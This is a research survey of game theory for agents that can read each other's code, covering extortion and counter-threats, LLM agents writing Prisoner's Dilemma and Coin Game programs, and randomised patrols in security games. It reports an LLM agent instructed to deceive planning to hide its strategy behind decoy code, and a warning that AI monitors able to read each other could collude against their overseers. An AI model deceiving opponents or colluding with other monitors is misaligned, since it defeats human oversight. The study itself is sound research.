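Elhauge's test for contrived threats can be written as code. Bob's program refuses to pay if Alice's program would not threaten NeverPay, a program that never pays. Suppose Alice's program threatens only targets that it expects to pay. It would leave NeverPay alone, so Bob's program refuses. Alice's program can predict this, so it makes no threat, and both keep their money. The programs don't simulate each other forever, because the test runs Alice's program against NeverPay, which doesn't read its opponent.

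Refusing to pay when it finds no proof protects Bob's program against programs that are hard to analyse, as a similar default protects DUPOC. It also avoids a logical problem. If Bob's program instead paid by default, and refused only when it could prove that Alice would spare NeverPay, it might have to prove that her search for a paying target would fail. PrudentBot has the same problem with opponents that search for proofs, and needs a stronger proof system for that step. For programs that can only search for proofs up to a fixed length, Duclaux and colleagues consider it an open question whether a proof that a search fails can fit within about the same length limit.

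### Ways around the test

The table compares Bob's testing program with one that always refuses, against four versions of Alice's program. Alice's result again comes first.

| Alice's program | Bob always refuses | Bob tests the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatens only those who would pay** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Threatens everyone and carries it out** | −500, −10,000 | +1,000, −1,000 |
| **Recognises the test program** | 0, 0 | +1,000, −1,000 |
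| **Launches a simpler program** | 0, 0 | +1,000, −1,000 |

Against the first two programs, Bob never does worse by testing than by refusing, and testing saves him $9,000 against the second. But if Bob tests and Alice's designer has read his code, the designer does best to write the second program. If Bob always refuses, that program loses $500, so the designer has no reason to write it.

Whether Bob should test or always refuse depends on what fraction of Alices would press the button whatever his policy. If he always refuses, he loses $10,000 to each of those Alices. If he tests, every Alice has a reason to threaten everyone, and he loses $1,000 to every one of them. Always refusing is better if fewer than one Alice in ten would press regardless.

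Threatening everyone can also cost Alice less than the table suggests. If her program presses the button after only 11 per cent of refusals, refusing costs Bob $1,100 on average, so he is still better off paying $1,000. Each refusal costs Alice only $55 on average.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes a similar calculation for a blackmailer who predicts whether the victim will pay. The blackmailer demands $1,000 and has a 0.09 per cent chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. A victim whose policy is to pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. A victim who refuses loses $900 on average, which implies harm of $1 million each time the blackmailer is wrong. Refusing is the better policy, but paying would be better if the error rate were 0.11 per cent.

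Both calculations compare whole policies, chosen before any threat arrives, as updateless decision theory does. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this policy selection.

The third program in the table contains a copy of NeverPay's text. It carries out its threat against that exact text and spares every other program that refuses, so it passes Bob's test at no cost. Duclaux and colleagues use a similar program, CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except an opponent whose text is exactly CUPOD's. Bob can respond by generating a new refusing program for each test. To pass, Alice's program would have to press the button against every program that seems to refuse, including real refusers, at $500 each. Bob's defense fails if her program can tell when he is testing it.

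In the fourth case, Alice's program reads Bob's and, if he would pay, launches a second program that threatens everyone. The second program would press the button against NeverPay, so it passes Bob's test. Bob could treat anything that Alice launches as part of her program, and ask whether she would have launched it against a target that never pays. But she may have deleted her own program by then, or a person may have decided to launch the second one. The second case in the table has the same problem, because a designer who had read Bob's test decided to write a program that threatens everyone.

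### Counter-threats

Bob can make threats costly as well as refuse to pay. Baumann's counter-threat is a button that costs Alice $2,000 and Bob $1,000 when he presses it. If Bob is certain to press it when Alice carries out her threat, her cost of doing so rises from $500 to $2,500. She then needs at least a 71 per cent chance that he will pay for the threat to be worthwhile, compared with one third before. Bob's loss also grows, from $10,000 to $11,000, but it falls from 20 times her cost to 4.4 times.

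The larger loss makes refusing riskier for Bob. He should now refuse only if he thinks the chance that Alice will press her button is below about 9 per cent, down from 10 per cent. His threat to retaliate also has the same credibility problem as hers, because once she has pressed her button, pressing his own costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing. Readable code can solve this by binding him in advance, and if Alice reads it and is deterred, he never pays the $1,000.

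Bob could also punish the threat itself by pressing his button as soon as Alice makes a demand. She would lose $2,000, so demanding $1,000 would leave her worse off even if he paid. She could respond by demanding more than $2,000, or by threatening to press her button if Bob presses his. If she has already committed to carrying out that threat, punishing her costs Bob $11,000, while paying and leaving his button alone costs him $1,000. Punishment therefore deters Alice only if she reads Bob's commitment before she makes her own.

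### Leaving punishment to others

Other agents can also punish extortionists, for instance by refusing to trade with them. Baumann argues that threats are pointless in a population whose members never give in and quickly punish anyone who makes them. He also thinks most agents should want such a population if they don't know whether they will be making or receiving threats. But punishers lose something too, and each agent would rather leave the punishing to others.

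Suppose Alice can demand $1,000 each year from one of ten programs, chosen at random, and the target always pays. Each of the ten can spend $50 a year on reading newcomers' code. Each program that reads Alice's code and finds that she makes threats refuses to trade with her, which costs her $300 a year. If four programs read her code, she loses $1,200 and has no reason to threaten anyone. If three do, she loses $900 and still makes a $100 profit.

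If exactly four programs read the code, none of them gains by stopping, because it would save $50 but Alice would start making threats, which would cost it $100 a year on average. If six read the code, any one of them can stop without Alice starting to make threats. If none do, a single program that starts pays $50 and deters nobody. So four readers and no readers are both equilibria, and the ten programs may end up with no readers.

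Readable programs can coordinate on punishment in the same way that copy-checkers coordinate on cooperation. All ten can submit the same text, which reads newcomers' code only if the other nine texts match it. A program that drops out saves $50, but it ends the scheme and loses $100 on average. The programs then have to check one another as well as the newcomers, and each has an incentive to leave that to the others too.

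Baumann also considers what happens if Alice's button takes $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If they don't coordinate, she can threaten them one by one without fear of retaliation. If they do, she has less to gain from each and risks retaliation from all ten. He suggests that an agent might therefore protect itself by splitting into parts that defend one another, although he isn't confident this would work.

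A third party also has to punish the right agent. In the three-player game from Cooper and colleagues, Player 1 has to punish whichever of the other two defects. Suppose its program simulates one of them at random and sees Player 2 defect. Player 2 may have broken the arrangement, or it may be responding to a defection by Player 3 that it saw in its own simulation. Cooper and colleagues solve this with programs that simulate a series of rounds using shared random numbers, so Player 1 can see who defected first. Punishing doesn't lower Player 1's payoff in this game, so it has no incentive to leave the job to others.

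Baumann warns that preparing a counter-threat may be indistinguishable from preparing a threat. Someone who sees that Bob has a button that hurts Alice may not be able to tell which he is doing. Bob's code can show that he presses the button only after Alice presses hers, but an observer has to read the code and trust that Bob will run it.

### Recognising one's own kind

Press and Dyson's extortionists get nothing from each other, which limits how far they can spread. They can avoid this if they recognise one another. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) describes zero-determinant players that carry a tag, cooperate with others that have it, and use their zero-determinant strategy on everyone else.

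Suppose these players use the factor-3 rule in a population of unconditional cooperators. Both types average 3 against their own type, but when the two types meet, the extortionists average 3.73 and the cooperators 1.91. The extortionists therefore do better whatever their share of the population, and they spread.

They keep this advantage only while the other players cannot recognise one another. If the others learn to, they do best by cooperating among themselves and defecting against the tagged players. Each player then gets 1 from a meeting between the two groups. A group that makes up 60 per cent of the population averages 2.2, and the other group averages 1.8. When both groups can recognise their own members, the larger group therefore grows, even if it consists of extortionists.

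Players that can't read a tag or code can only recognise each other by their moves. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) studied strategies that evolved a "handshake", a distinctive series of opening moves. One strategy defected, then cooperated, then played tit-for-tat with anyone who gave the right response and defected against everyone else. Strategies with handshakes were better at keeping others out of their population but worse at spreading into new ones, because any distinctive handshake includes a defection. Programs that can read each other's code can recognise their own kind without having to defect.

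*The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999) studies players who mostly copy existing strategies and can identify how an opponent will behave before they play. According to the published version (2007), the long-run outcome becomes more efficient as this recognition becomes more accurate, and is efficient if recognition is perfect. The strategies that emerge reward opponents who are likely to play the same way and punish those who are likely to play differently. Such strategies would punish an extortionist in a population of cooperators, but they could also punish a harmless program for being unusual.

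## Experiments with agents that read each other

Strategies that reward similar opponents work only if players can tell how an opponent's program will behave. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can do this. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library, gave each model the code, and asked it to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the right answers.

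The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6 per cent of the programs. Several others scored above 85 per cent when told to reason step by step. This instruction helped weaker models most, raising Mistral Small's score from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. The models might have recognised well-known strategies by name, so the researchers also replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. After this change, o4-mini still got 84.2 per cent right. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

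The models made more mistakes on the 85 programs that use random numbers than on the 154 that don't. Such a program may cooperate ten times in one run and defect in the next, so its code may not determine the answer.

The test is more relevant to a cooperator than to an exploiter. CooperateBot and tit-for-tat both cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates, so the right answer is "yes" for both. An exploiter would want to know which one retaliates against defection.

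### Language models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write such programs and play them against each other. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, Kimi-K2. Before each round, an agent read its opponent's program from the previous round, wrote a plan and turned it into a new program. The two programs played ten moves, during which each could also read the other's current code. Each pair played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

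The agents played either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin and loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

The researchers gave each agent one of three sets of instructions. Selfish agents were told only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents were told to do this as cooperatively as they could, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped, including through the way they wrote their code.

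All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the amount moderate, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. One reason may be that cooperative agents used what they read to protect themselves. According to a second language model's classification of the programs, cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures to the opponent's last program, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation.

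In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent saw from its opponent's code that the opponent chose moves by a fixed rule with no randomness. It planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next move and pick the most profitable reply, and to hide the prediction behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program has no decoy function or misleading comments, and anyone who reads it can see the prediction step. This may be partly because the instructions for writing the code prohibited comments.

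Programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and later relied more on the opponent's past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up close to tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat doesn't require reading the opponent's code, so repetition may account for much of the cooperation.

The researchers put the average payoffs into a model where types that earn more than average become more common, to see which type would prevail in the long run. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write, whereas a good Coin Game program has to plan movements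 on a grid. The model responds to any difference in payoffs, however small, and the payoffs come from a limited number of games between copies of one language model.

A smaller experiment tested whether agents can recognise similar agents without identical code. Without seeing the other's code, two copies of another model, DeepSeek-V3, each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten games of 20 moves, the programs cooperated 85.5 per cent of the time. After a move on which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This approach avoids the fragility of Tennenholtz's copy-checker, but the instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit-for-tat, which could have produced much the same result.

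### Varying how much the programs can see

Every agent in these games could read its opponent, so the results don't show how much difference reading made. Duclaux and colleagues varied how well opponents could read each other, using computer simulations of eight fixed programs instead of language models. They did this with a transparency map, a function that takes a program and returns the belief an opponent receives about it, as probabilities over the possible programs. Opponents can read a program perfectly if the map always puts all the probability on the actual program, and they learn nothing if it gives the same belief for every program.

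For the cases in between, the researchers spread the probability over programs that resemble the actual one. A program at distance d from it gets a probability proportional to

e^(−d/T),

where a higher T makes the belief vaguer. They measured distance in two ways. The behavioural distance is the number of opponents, out of the eight, against which two programs act differently. The syntactic distance is roughly the share of the code that someone would have to edit to turn one program into the other.

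For example, suppose there are only three programs, the actual one and two others at distances 1 and 2 from it. With T = 1, the belief assigns 67 per cent to the actual program and 24 and 9 per cent to the others. With T = 2, the actual program's share falls to 51 per cent.

The two distances use different scales, so Duclaux and colleagues convert both into a transparency level between 0 and 1, the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a single program drawn at random from the belief would remove. Eight equally likely programs carry 3 bits of uncertainty. At a level of 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, about as much as in a choice between three equally likely programs.

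The programs also differ in caution, the probability that must fall on opponents with which a program would cooperate before it does so. The researchers raised the transparency level in steps of 0.01 at each level of caution. They looked for program equilibria at every step and simulated populations from random starting mixtures. Mutual cooperation paid 2, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 3 and a lone cooperator −1. The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

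| Caution | Behavioural distance | Syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Below them, almost all ended in mutual defection, and the rest, at a few low levels, cycled between programs without settling. Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level, even those where every population ended in cooperation.

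As beliefs become sharper, switching to an exploitative program shifts more of the opponent's belief onto programs the opponent would defect against, so it defects too. More cautious programs have higher thresholds because they need a sharper belief before they cooperate with anyone.

At full transparency, this also protected agents that anyone could exploit. In 955 of 1,000 populations, CooperateBot survived alongside DUPOC and a program that copies what its opponent would do to CooperateBot. A DefectBot entering such a population would earn 3 from each CooperateBot and nothing from the others, so on average it would earn more than the cooperators' payoff of 2 only if CooperateBots made up over two thirds of the population.

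Conditional cooperators did well in the simulations partly because of which programs the researchers included. When they added a program that cooperates with everyone except exact copies of DUPOC, and a similar one aimed at CUPOD, 2.5 per cent of populations failed to reach full cooperation. The first program gives DefectBot a payoff of 3 and DUPOC nothing, so it rewards defectors and punishes a conditional cooperator that it recognises by its text. When the researchers added another conditional cooperator, which this program didn't recognise, all populations reached cooperation again.

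The sharp thresholds also depend on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs have to be. Under the opposite assumption, populations still cooperate when transparency is high. But for the more cautious programs, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear as it rises and then return, so more transparency doesn't always mean more cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger when AI systems are used to check each other, for instance by reporting each other's misconduct. If each system gains by reporting the other but both would be better off if neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means colluding against the people who rely on them. Someone who sets up such checks would want to keep transparency between the systems below the threshold. Agents' ability to read each other protects them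 from exploitation by each other, but it can also harm a third party, as it harmed the auctioneer when bidders published matching contracts.

### When only one side can read

In these simulations both sides learned about each other. The earlier paper *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. It shows mathematically that if the simulating player then best-responds, who gains depends on the game.

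Reading helps both sides when distrust is the only obstacle to a deal. Suppose a saver with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI system manage the money. If the system is honest, the two sides split a profit of $50,000. If it is not, the company takes the whole $150,000. Without a way to check, the saver keeps the money in the bank. Now suppose the saver can pay $7,000 to test a copy of the system and see what it will do. In one equilibrium, the company cheats 7 per cent of the time, and the saver tests five times out of six and otherwise invests without testing. On average the saver gains $16,250 and the company $25,000.

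If the price of the test halves, the company cheats half as often, but the saver doesn't test more often. Cheating brings $150,000 when it succeeds, so the saver has to test just often enough that it succeeds one time in six, which makes it worth no more than the $25,000 from honesty. The equilibrium in which the company always cheats and the saver stays away also remains.

In a guessing game where the reader wins if both players name the same number, reading the other player's decision procedure helps only the reader. More generally, in any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, reading never leaves the reader worse off or the other player better off.

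Reading can also hurt the reader. In this game, Row can read Column's choice for free (Row's payoff comes first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Row can't read Column's choice, Left is better for Column whatever Row does. Row expects this and plays Bottom, which gives Row 2 and Column 1. If Row reads Column's choice and best-responds, Column can play Right, and Row then does best with Top, which gives Row 1 and Column 2. Row is in the same position as the perfect predictor in Chicken. The first outcome is still an equilibrium as long as reading is free, but even a small bonus to Row for reading would eliminate it.

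When cooperation depends on a secret, both sides lose if one of them can predict it. Two people could start a business that pays each of them 100, with the profit kept in an account that one of them protects with a password. The other could steal the money only by guessing the password, and a wrong guess would lead to prison, so they wouldn't try. But if they can simulate how their partner chooses a password, they can steal the money safely. The partner with the password foresees this and never joins the business.

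The paper also discusses Chicken and a game about threats. If reading carries no penalty and even brings a small bonus, the only remaining equilibrium favours the player who can be read. If Bob reads Alice, she commits to her threat and he pays. If Alice reads Bob, he commits to refusing and she makes no threat. This is good news for readable targets if the reader always best-responds, as the model assumes. The model does not cover an Alice who reads that Bob will refuse and presses her button anyway.

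### Learners that predict each other

Learning agents that could read each other also did badly in Chicken. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) trained pairs of simple agents that could predict each other's move before choosing their own. As in Oesterheld's program, each agent had to act without a prediction some of the time, at least one time in a thousand. Each pair played a single game, adjusted their policies and played again, repeating this 1,000 times.

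Predicting the opponent's move was not enough to produce cooperation. Agents that ignored their opponent's learning ended up defecting against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when they started close to a policy of copying the move they predicted. Against an opponent that copies almost perfectly, always cooperating scores slightly higher than copying, because it avoids punishment for an accidental defection. The agents therefore drifted towards always cooperating, which made it advantageous to defect against them.

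Agents using LOLA, which accounts for how the opponent will learn, did much better. The table shows the average payoffs when both agents assumed the opponent's updates were a given number of times their real size. Two drivers who both swerve, or two players who both cooperate, would get 30 each.

| Assumed size of the opponent's updates | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.80 | 22.50 |
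| 3 | 29.79 | 21.17 |
| 10 | 28.98 | 19.94 |
| 30 | 23.89 | 19.66 |

The figures for Chicken are close to 20, the average when one driver gets 40 for going straight and the other gets 0 for swerving. Each driver lost 30 in a crash. An agent that assumed updates of three times the real size averaged 33.00, while its opponent, which assumed the real size, got 9.80. But an agent that assumed ten times the real size got 0, and its opponent got almost 40.

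In some runs with a related method, the winner stopped predicting its opponent and went straight, like the driver who throws out the steering wheel. The other agent learned to swerve. When Hutter used simplified versions of the two methods and the agents assumed very large updates, both went straight, each expecting the other to swerve.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite this work as evidence that transparent learners do not reach cooperation. Their reading fits many of the results in Chicken but not those in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The work also differs from the ablation by Weis and colleagues, in which agents defected after being told whom they faced but could not read other learners' policies.

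### The missing threat

Punishing a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma benefits the punisher, who gets 1 instead of 0 by defecting too, whereas Alice loses $500 by pressing her button. In the Coin Game, taking the other player's coin also earns a point. These experiments therefore show that reading each other can help agents cooperate when they lose little by refusing a bad deal. They don't measure which of the two equilibria in Alice and Bob's game readable agents would reach.

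Hutter's version of Chicken comes closer, because a driver who refuses to swerve for a determined opponent suffers as well. But both drivers can make the same threat, whereas only Alice has a button. A more direct test would give only one agent a threat that would harm both if carried out, and separately vary whether each agent can read the other.

Mistakes in reading would also do more harm in such a test. Suppose an agent judges programs correctly 88 per cent of the time, about as often as o4-mini. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a program it judges cooperative brings 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 on average, compared with 1 from mutual defection. If Bob judges from Alice's code that she won't press the button, and refuses to pay, he loses 0.12 × $10,000 = $1,200 on average, which is $200 more than she asked for.

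## Randomised commitment in security games

Bob loses money when he misreads a program that has already settled what it will do. An agent can also make itself unpredictable on purpose, by publishing the probabilities of its actions and using them to pick each action at random. The probabilities are its policy, and the action picked on one occasion is the draw. Security games, which model guards, patrols and inspections, show how much of the policy and the draw an agent can let others read before they gain from it.

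### One guard and two paintings

A museum has one guard and two buildings, one with a painting worth 4 and the other with a painting worth 1. A thief watches the museum for some weeks and then picks a building to rob. If the guard is there, the thief gets nothing. Otherwise the thief gains the painting's value and the museum loses it.

If the guard always stands by the better painting, the thief takes the other one and the museum loses 1. If the guard always stands by the lesser painting, the museum loses 4. The museum therefore loses at least 1 if the guard's post is fixed.

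Suppose the guard stands by the better painting with probability p each night, and the thief knows p. On average, the thief gains 4(1 − p) by going for the better painting and p by going for the other.

| Guard at the better painting | Thief's gain from the better painting | Thief's gain from the lesser painting | Museum's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
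| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The museum does best at p = 0.8, where the two gains are equal and it loses 0.8 on average whichever building the thief chooses. The museum is called the leader and the thief the follower, and the 80 and 20 per cent are called coverage probabilities.

Even an obvious gap in the guard's routine can be harmless. Suppose the museum has a third building with a painting worth 2. The guard's best strategy is now to cover the painting worth 4 two thirds of the time, the one worth 2 one third of the time, and the one worth 1 never. The thief gains 1.33 on average by trying to steal either of the guarded paintings, which is more than the unguarded one is worth, so knowing about the gap doesn't help the thief.

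### Public policy, secret draw

The thief in the first example knows the 80 and 20 per cent probabilities but not where the guard is tonight. If the thief also learns the draw, the museum loses the unguarded painting every time, for an average loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. That is twice the loss without the leak, and more than the museum would lose with a fixed guard. A patient thief who sees every night's draw can do even better by waiting until the guard is with the lesser painting and taking the one worth 4.

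If a thief who strikes on a given night has learned the draw with probability λ, the museum's expected loss is 0.8 + 0.8λ. When λ is one quarter, this equals 1, the expected loss if the guard always stays with the better painting. The 80 and 20 per cent probabilities are therefore best until λ reaches one quarter, after which the guard should never leave the better painting.

Cryptographers follow a similar rule. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns the whole method, as long as the key stays secret. The guard's policy corresponds to the method, and the random draw corresponds to the key. But a cipher with a secret key can keep an enemy from learning almost anything, while the thief still gains 0.8 on average. The guard also needs a new draw every night, because the thief can see where the guard stood the night before.

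The guard's position each night has to be drawn independently of earlier nights. Suppose the guard never spends two nights in a row with the lesser painting, and after each night with the better one switches to the lesser with probability one quarter. Over a year, this guard still spends about 80 per cent of nights with the better painting, as published. But after a night with the lesser painting, the thief knows the guard will be with the better one, and takes the lesser for a gain of 1. After a night with the better painting, the thief tries for the better one and gains 4 × 1/4 = 1 on average. The museum therefore loses 1 on average every night, the same as with a fixed guard.

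The timing of the agent's random choice also matters. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, stress that committing to a distribution over deployments differs from choosing a deployment at random and then committing to it. In the second case, an attacker who observes the commitment sees the draw. Some defences, such as walls and steel doors, stay where they are, so the defender has to commit to a single deployment. Wong's *Strategic adversarial analysis of a game theory security model*, a study for Australia's defence science agency, models a defender who reinforces some nodes of a network and an attacker who sees which ones before choosing what to attack. The best the defender can do is pick the fixed layout that loses least.

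### What a leader gains by randomising

Von Stengel and Zamir proved that a leader who can publish probabilities does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game. To match a given equilibrium, the leader can publish the strategy it would play there. The follower's equilibrium action is a best response to that strategy, so the follower has no reason to do anything else. If several actions are equally good for the follower, the theorem assumes that it picks the one the leader prefers. The leader can usually ensure this by changing the probabilities very slightly.

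A leader limited to fixed commitments, by contrast, can do worse than in simultaneous play. A museum that has to announce a fixed post loses 1, but it loses only 0.8 in the equilibrium where it and the thief choose at the same time. A leader who can choose between fixed and randomised commitments sometimes does best with a fixed one, as in Chicken.

Korzhyk and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, give an example in which each step helps the leader (Row's payoff comes first):

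| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without a commitment, Top is better for Row whatever Column does, so Column expects Top and plays Left, and Row gets 1. If Row commits to Bottom, Column plays Right and Row gets 2. If Row commits to playing each row half the time, Left and Right each give Column an average of 0.5. If Column then picks Right, Row gets the average of 3 and 2, which is 2.5. Row can avoid depending on how Column breaks the tie by playing Bottom 51 per cent of the time, which makes Right strictly better for Column and still gives Row an average of 2.49.

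Row gains by playing Top as often as it can while Column still prefers Right. As a result, Column gets about 0.5 instead of the 1 it would get in the Nash equilibrium. An agent can therefore exploit a predictable follower more precisely by publishing a lottery over its actions than by committing to a fixed action.

### Airports and flights

Security forces have used schedules based on these games. Korzhyk and colleagues describe two systems that were in use by 2011. ARMOR, at Los Angeles International Airport, helped the police decide when to set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and which terminals to patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs. IRIS helped the US Federal Air Marshals Service assign armed marshals to commercial flights. The US Transportation Security Administration was testing a third system, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports, and the Coast Guard was having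 one developed for port patrols.

It is difficult to measure whether such schedules prevent attacks, because attacks on airports are rare and an attacker who gives up after watching the patrols usually leaves no record. Korzhyk and colleagues used computer-generated games to study the narrower question of whether the published strategy is still a sensible choice if the attacker never looks at it.

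The museum can use its published probabilities even if the thief has not watched the guard. A thief who expects those probabilities, 80 and 20 per cent, is indifferent between the buildings. If the thief goes for the better painting one time in five, the guard is equally useful in either building. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so the published probabilities are also part of a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this holds for every security game in which the attacker strikes one target and the defender's units can always cover fewer targets than their schedule allows, even if the defender's loss does not equal the attacker's gain. In such games, the defender can use the published strategy without knowing whether anyone is watching.

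Air marshals break the second condition, because they fly out and have to fly back. In one of the paper's examples, a single team can take either of two round trips of two flights each. The flights on the second trip never tempt the attacker, who would gain at most 1 from them. The payoffs for the first trip are artificial, but they show the problem clearly:

| | Defender, if marshals are aboard | Defender, if not | Attacker, if marshals are aboard | Attacker, if not |
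|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight 1** | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| **Flight 2** | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

The defender wants any attack to fall on flight 1. If the marshals always take flight 1, the attacker prefers flight 2, and the defender gets −2. If they take flight 1 half the time, the attacker expects 3.5 from either flight. If they take it slightly less than half the time, the attacker prefers flight 1, and the defender expects almost 9.5. The defender's best published schedule therefore puts the marshals on flight 2 about half the time, even though the attacker won't target it.

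If the attacker can't see the schedule, the defender gains nothing by sending marshals where nobody will attack, and does better to put them on the first trip every time. The attacker expects this and strikes flight 2, so the defender gets −2 in the only Nash equilibrium. The published schedule therefore helps the defender only if the attacker reads it.

The two strategies would coincide if the marshals could cover flight 2 without covering flight 1. Korzhyk and colleagues consider letting them fly some legs as civilians, but the marshals would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on those legs, and attackers would have to believe them.

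The problem seems to be uncommon when there is only one attack. For each combination of settings, the researchers generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. With one attack and units that each had to cover two or three targets at once, the published strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games. That share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. This is encouraging for the air marshals, who have many possible tours. The published strategy failed to be a Nash strategy much more often when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once.

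A defender can lose more when attackers can't read its policy, as an example with two simultaneous attacks shows. The defender has one guard and three targets. It loses 11 from an attack on the most sensitive target, or 10 if the guard is there. It loses 3 from an attack on either of the others, or nothing if the guard is there. If the attackers can read the policy, the guard should spend two thirds of the time at the sensitive target. The attackers then prefer the other two, and the defender loses 5 on average. If they can't read it, changing the policy doesn't affect where they attack. The guard reduces the loss at the sensitive target by only 1, so in equilibrium it stays with the others. One attack then always hits the sensitive target, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. Most of the guard's value at the sensitive target comes from discouraging attacks there, which depends on the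 attackers being able to read the policy.

### Attackers who feign preferences

To choose the best probabilities, the defender has to know what the attacker wants, but the attacker can pick a target from the published probabilities without knowing the defender's payoffs. A defender can try to learn the attacker's preferences by publishing different policies and seeing how the attacker responds. This makes the defender a learning agent, with the weakness that extortionists exploited in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

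*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, by Gan, Guo and colleagues, gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, but the attacker gains 3 from A and only 1 from B. If the defender knows these payoffs, the guard covers A three quarters of the time. The attacker then expects 0.75 from either target and is assumed to attack A, so the defender loses 0.25 on average.

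Suppose the attacker behaves from the beginning as if A were also worth 1. The defender learns these false preferences and splits the guard's time evenly. The attacker strikes A and gains 1.5 on average, twice as much as before, while the defender's loss doubles to 0.5. The defender cannot detect this, since an attacker who really valued both targets equally might do exactly the same.

The attacker's deception depends on acting as if it had the preferences it feigns. If the defender covers A half the time and B only 49 per cent of the time, an attacker with those preferences would strike B. The real attacker must then either strike B too, gaining about 0.5, or strike A and reveal the lie. The attacker would now do better by telling the truth or a different lie.

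The paper proves that an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to the maximin strategy, which minimises the defender's loss against the worst possible attacker. A defender can calculate this strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so the effort to learn is wasted. But a deceived defender who plays it is no worse off than one who never tried to learn. In the museum example, the thief would gain nothing by pretending, because the split of 80 and 20 per cent is already the maximin strategy.

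The remedy is for the defender to publish a rule for how it will use what it learns, and to choose that rule knowing that attackers may lie. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of such a lie. Rangers can patrol one of two areas, and a poacher who runs into them loses 1. In half the seasons, a successful raid gains the poacher 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2. In the other half, it gains 1 in either area. The rangers do best to spend three quarters of their time in area 1 in the first kind of season, and half in the second. An honest poacher then makes nothing on average in either kind. But a poacher who pretends in the first kind of season that it is the second faces an even patrol, and gains 1 on average by raiding area 1.

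The rangers can prevent this by patrolling area 1 slightly more whenever the poacher seems to value both areas equally. A poacher who does value them equally then raids area 2. A poacher who is only pretending to must also raid area 2, and loses about a third on average in a season when area 2 is worth little. The change lowers the rangers' average payoff by only 0.005 in seasons when the poacher's preferences are genuine. Over both kinds of season they average 0.2475, compared with 0 if they let themselves be deceived.

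Gan, Xu and colleagues show that in general leader and follower games, finding even an approximately optimal rule of this kind is computationally intractable in the worst case. For security games, Gan, Guo and colleagues found a fast method that works if the defender judges each rule by the worst ratio of its payoff under the rule to the payoff it would get against honest attackers.

### Attackers who see only a sample

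A thief who watches for a few weeks will see perhaps twenty draws and has to estimate the probabilities from them. In the museum example, a wrong estimate makes no difference, because the museum loses 0.8 whichever painting the thief chooses. With three paintings, a mistaken thief may choose the unguarded one, and the museum then loses 1 instead of 1.33. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, explain that in zero-sum games the leader has already planned for the follower's most damaging response, so the follower's mistakes cannot increase the leader's loss.

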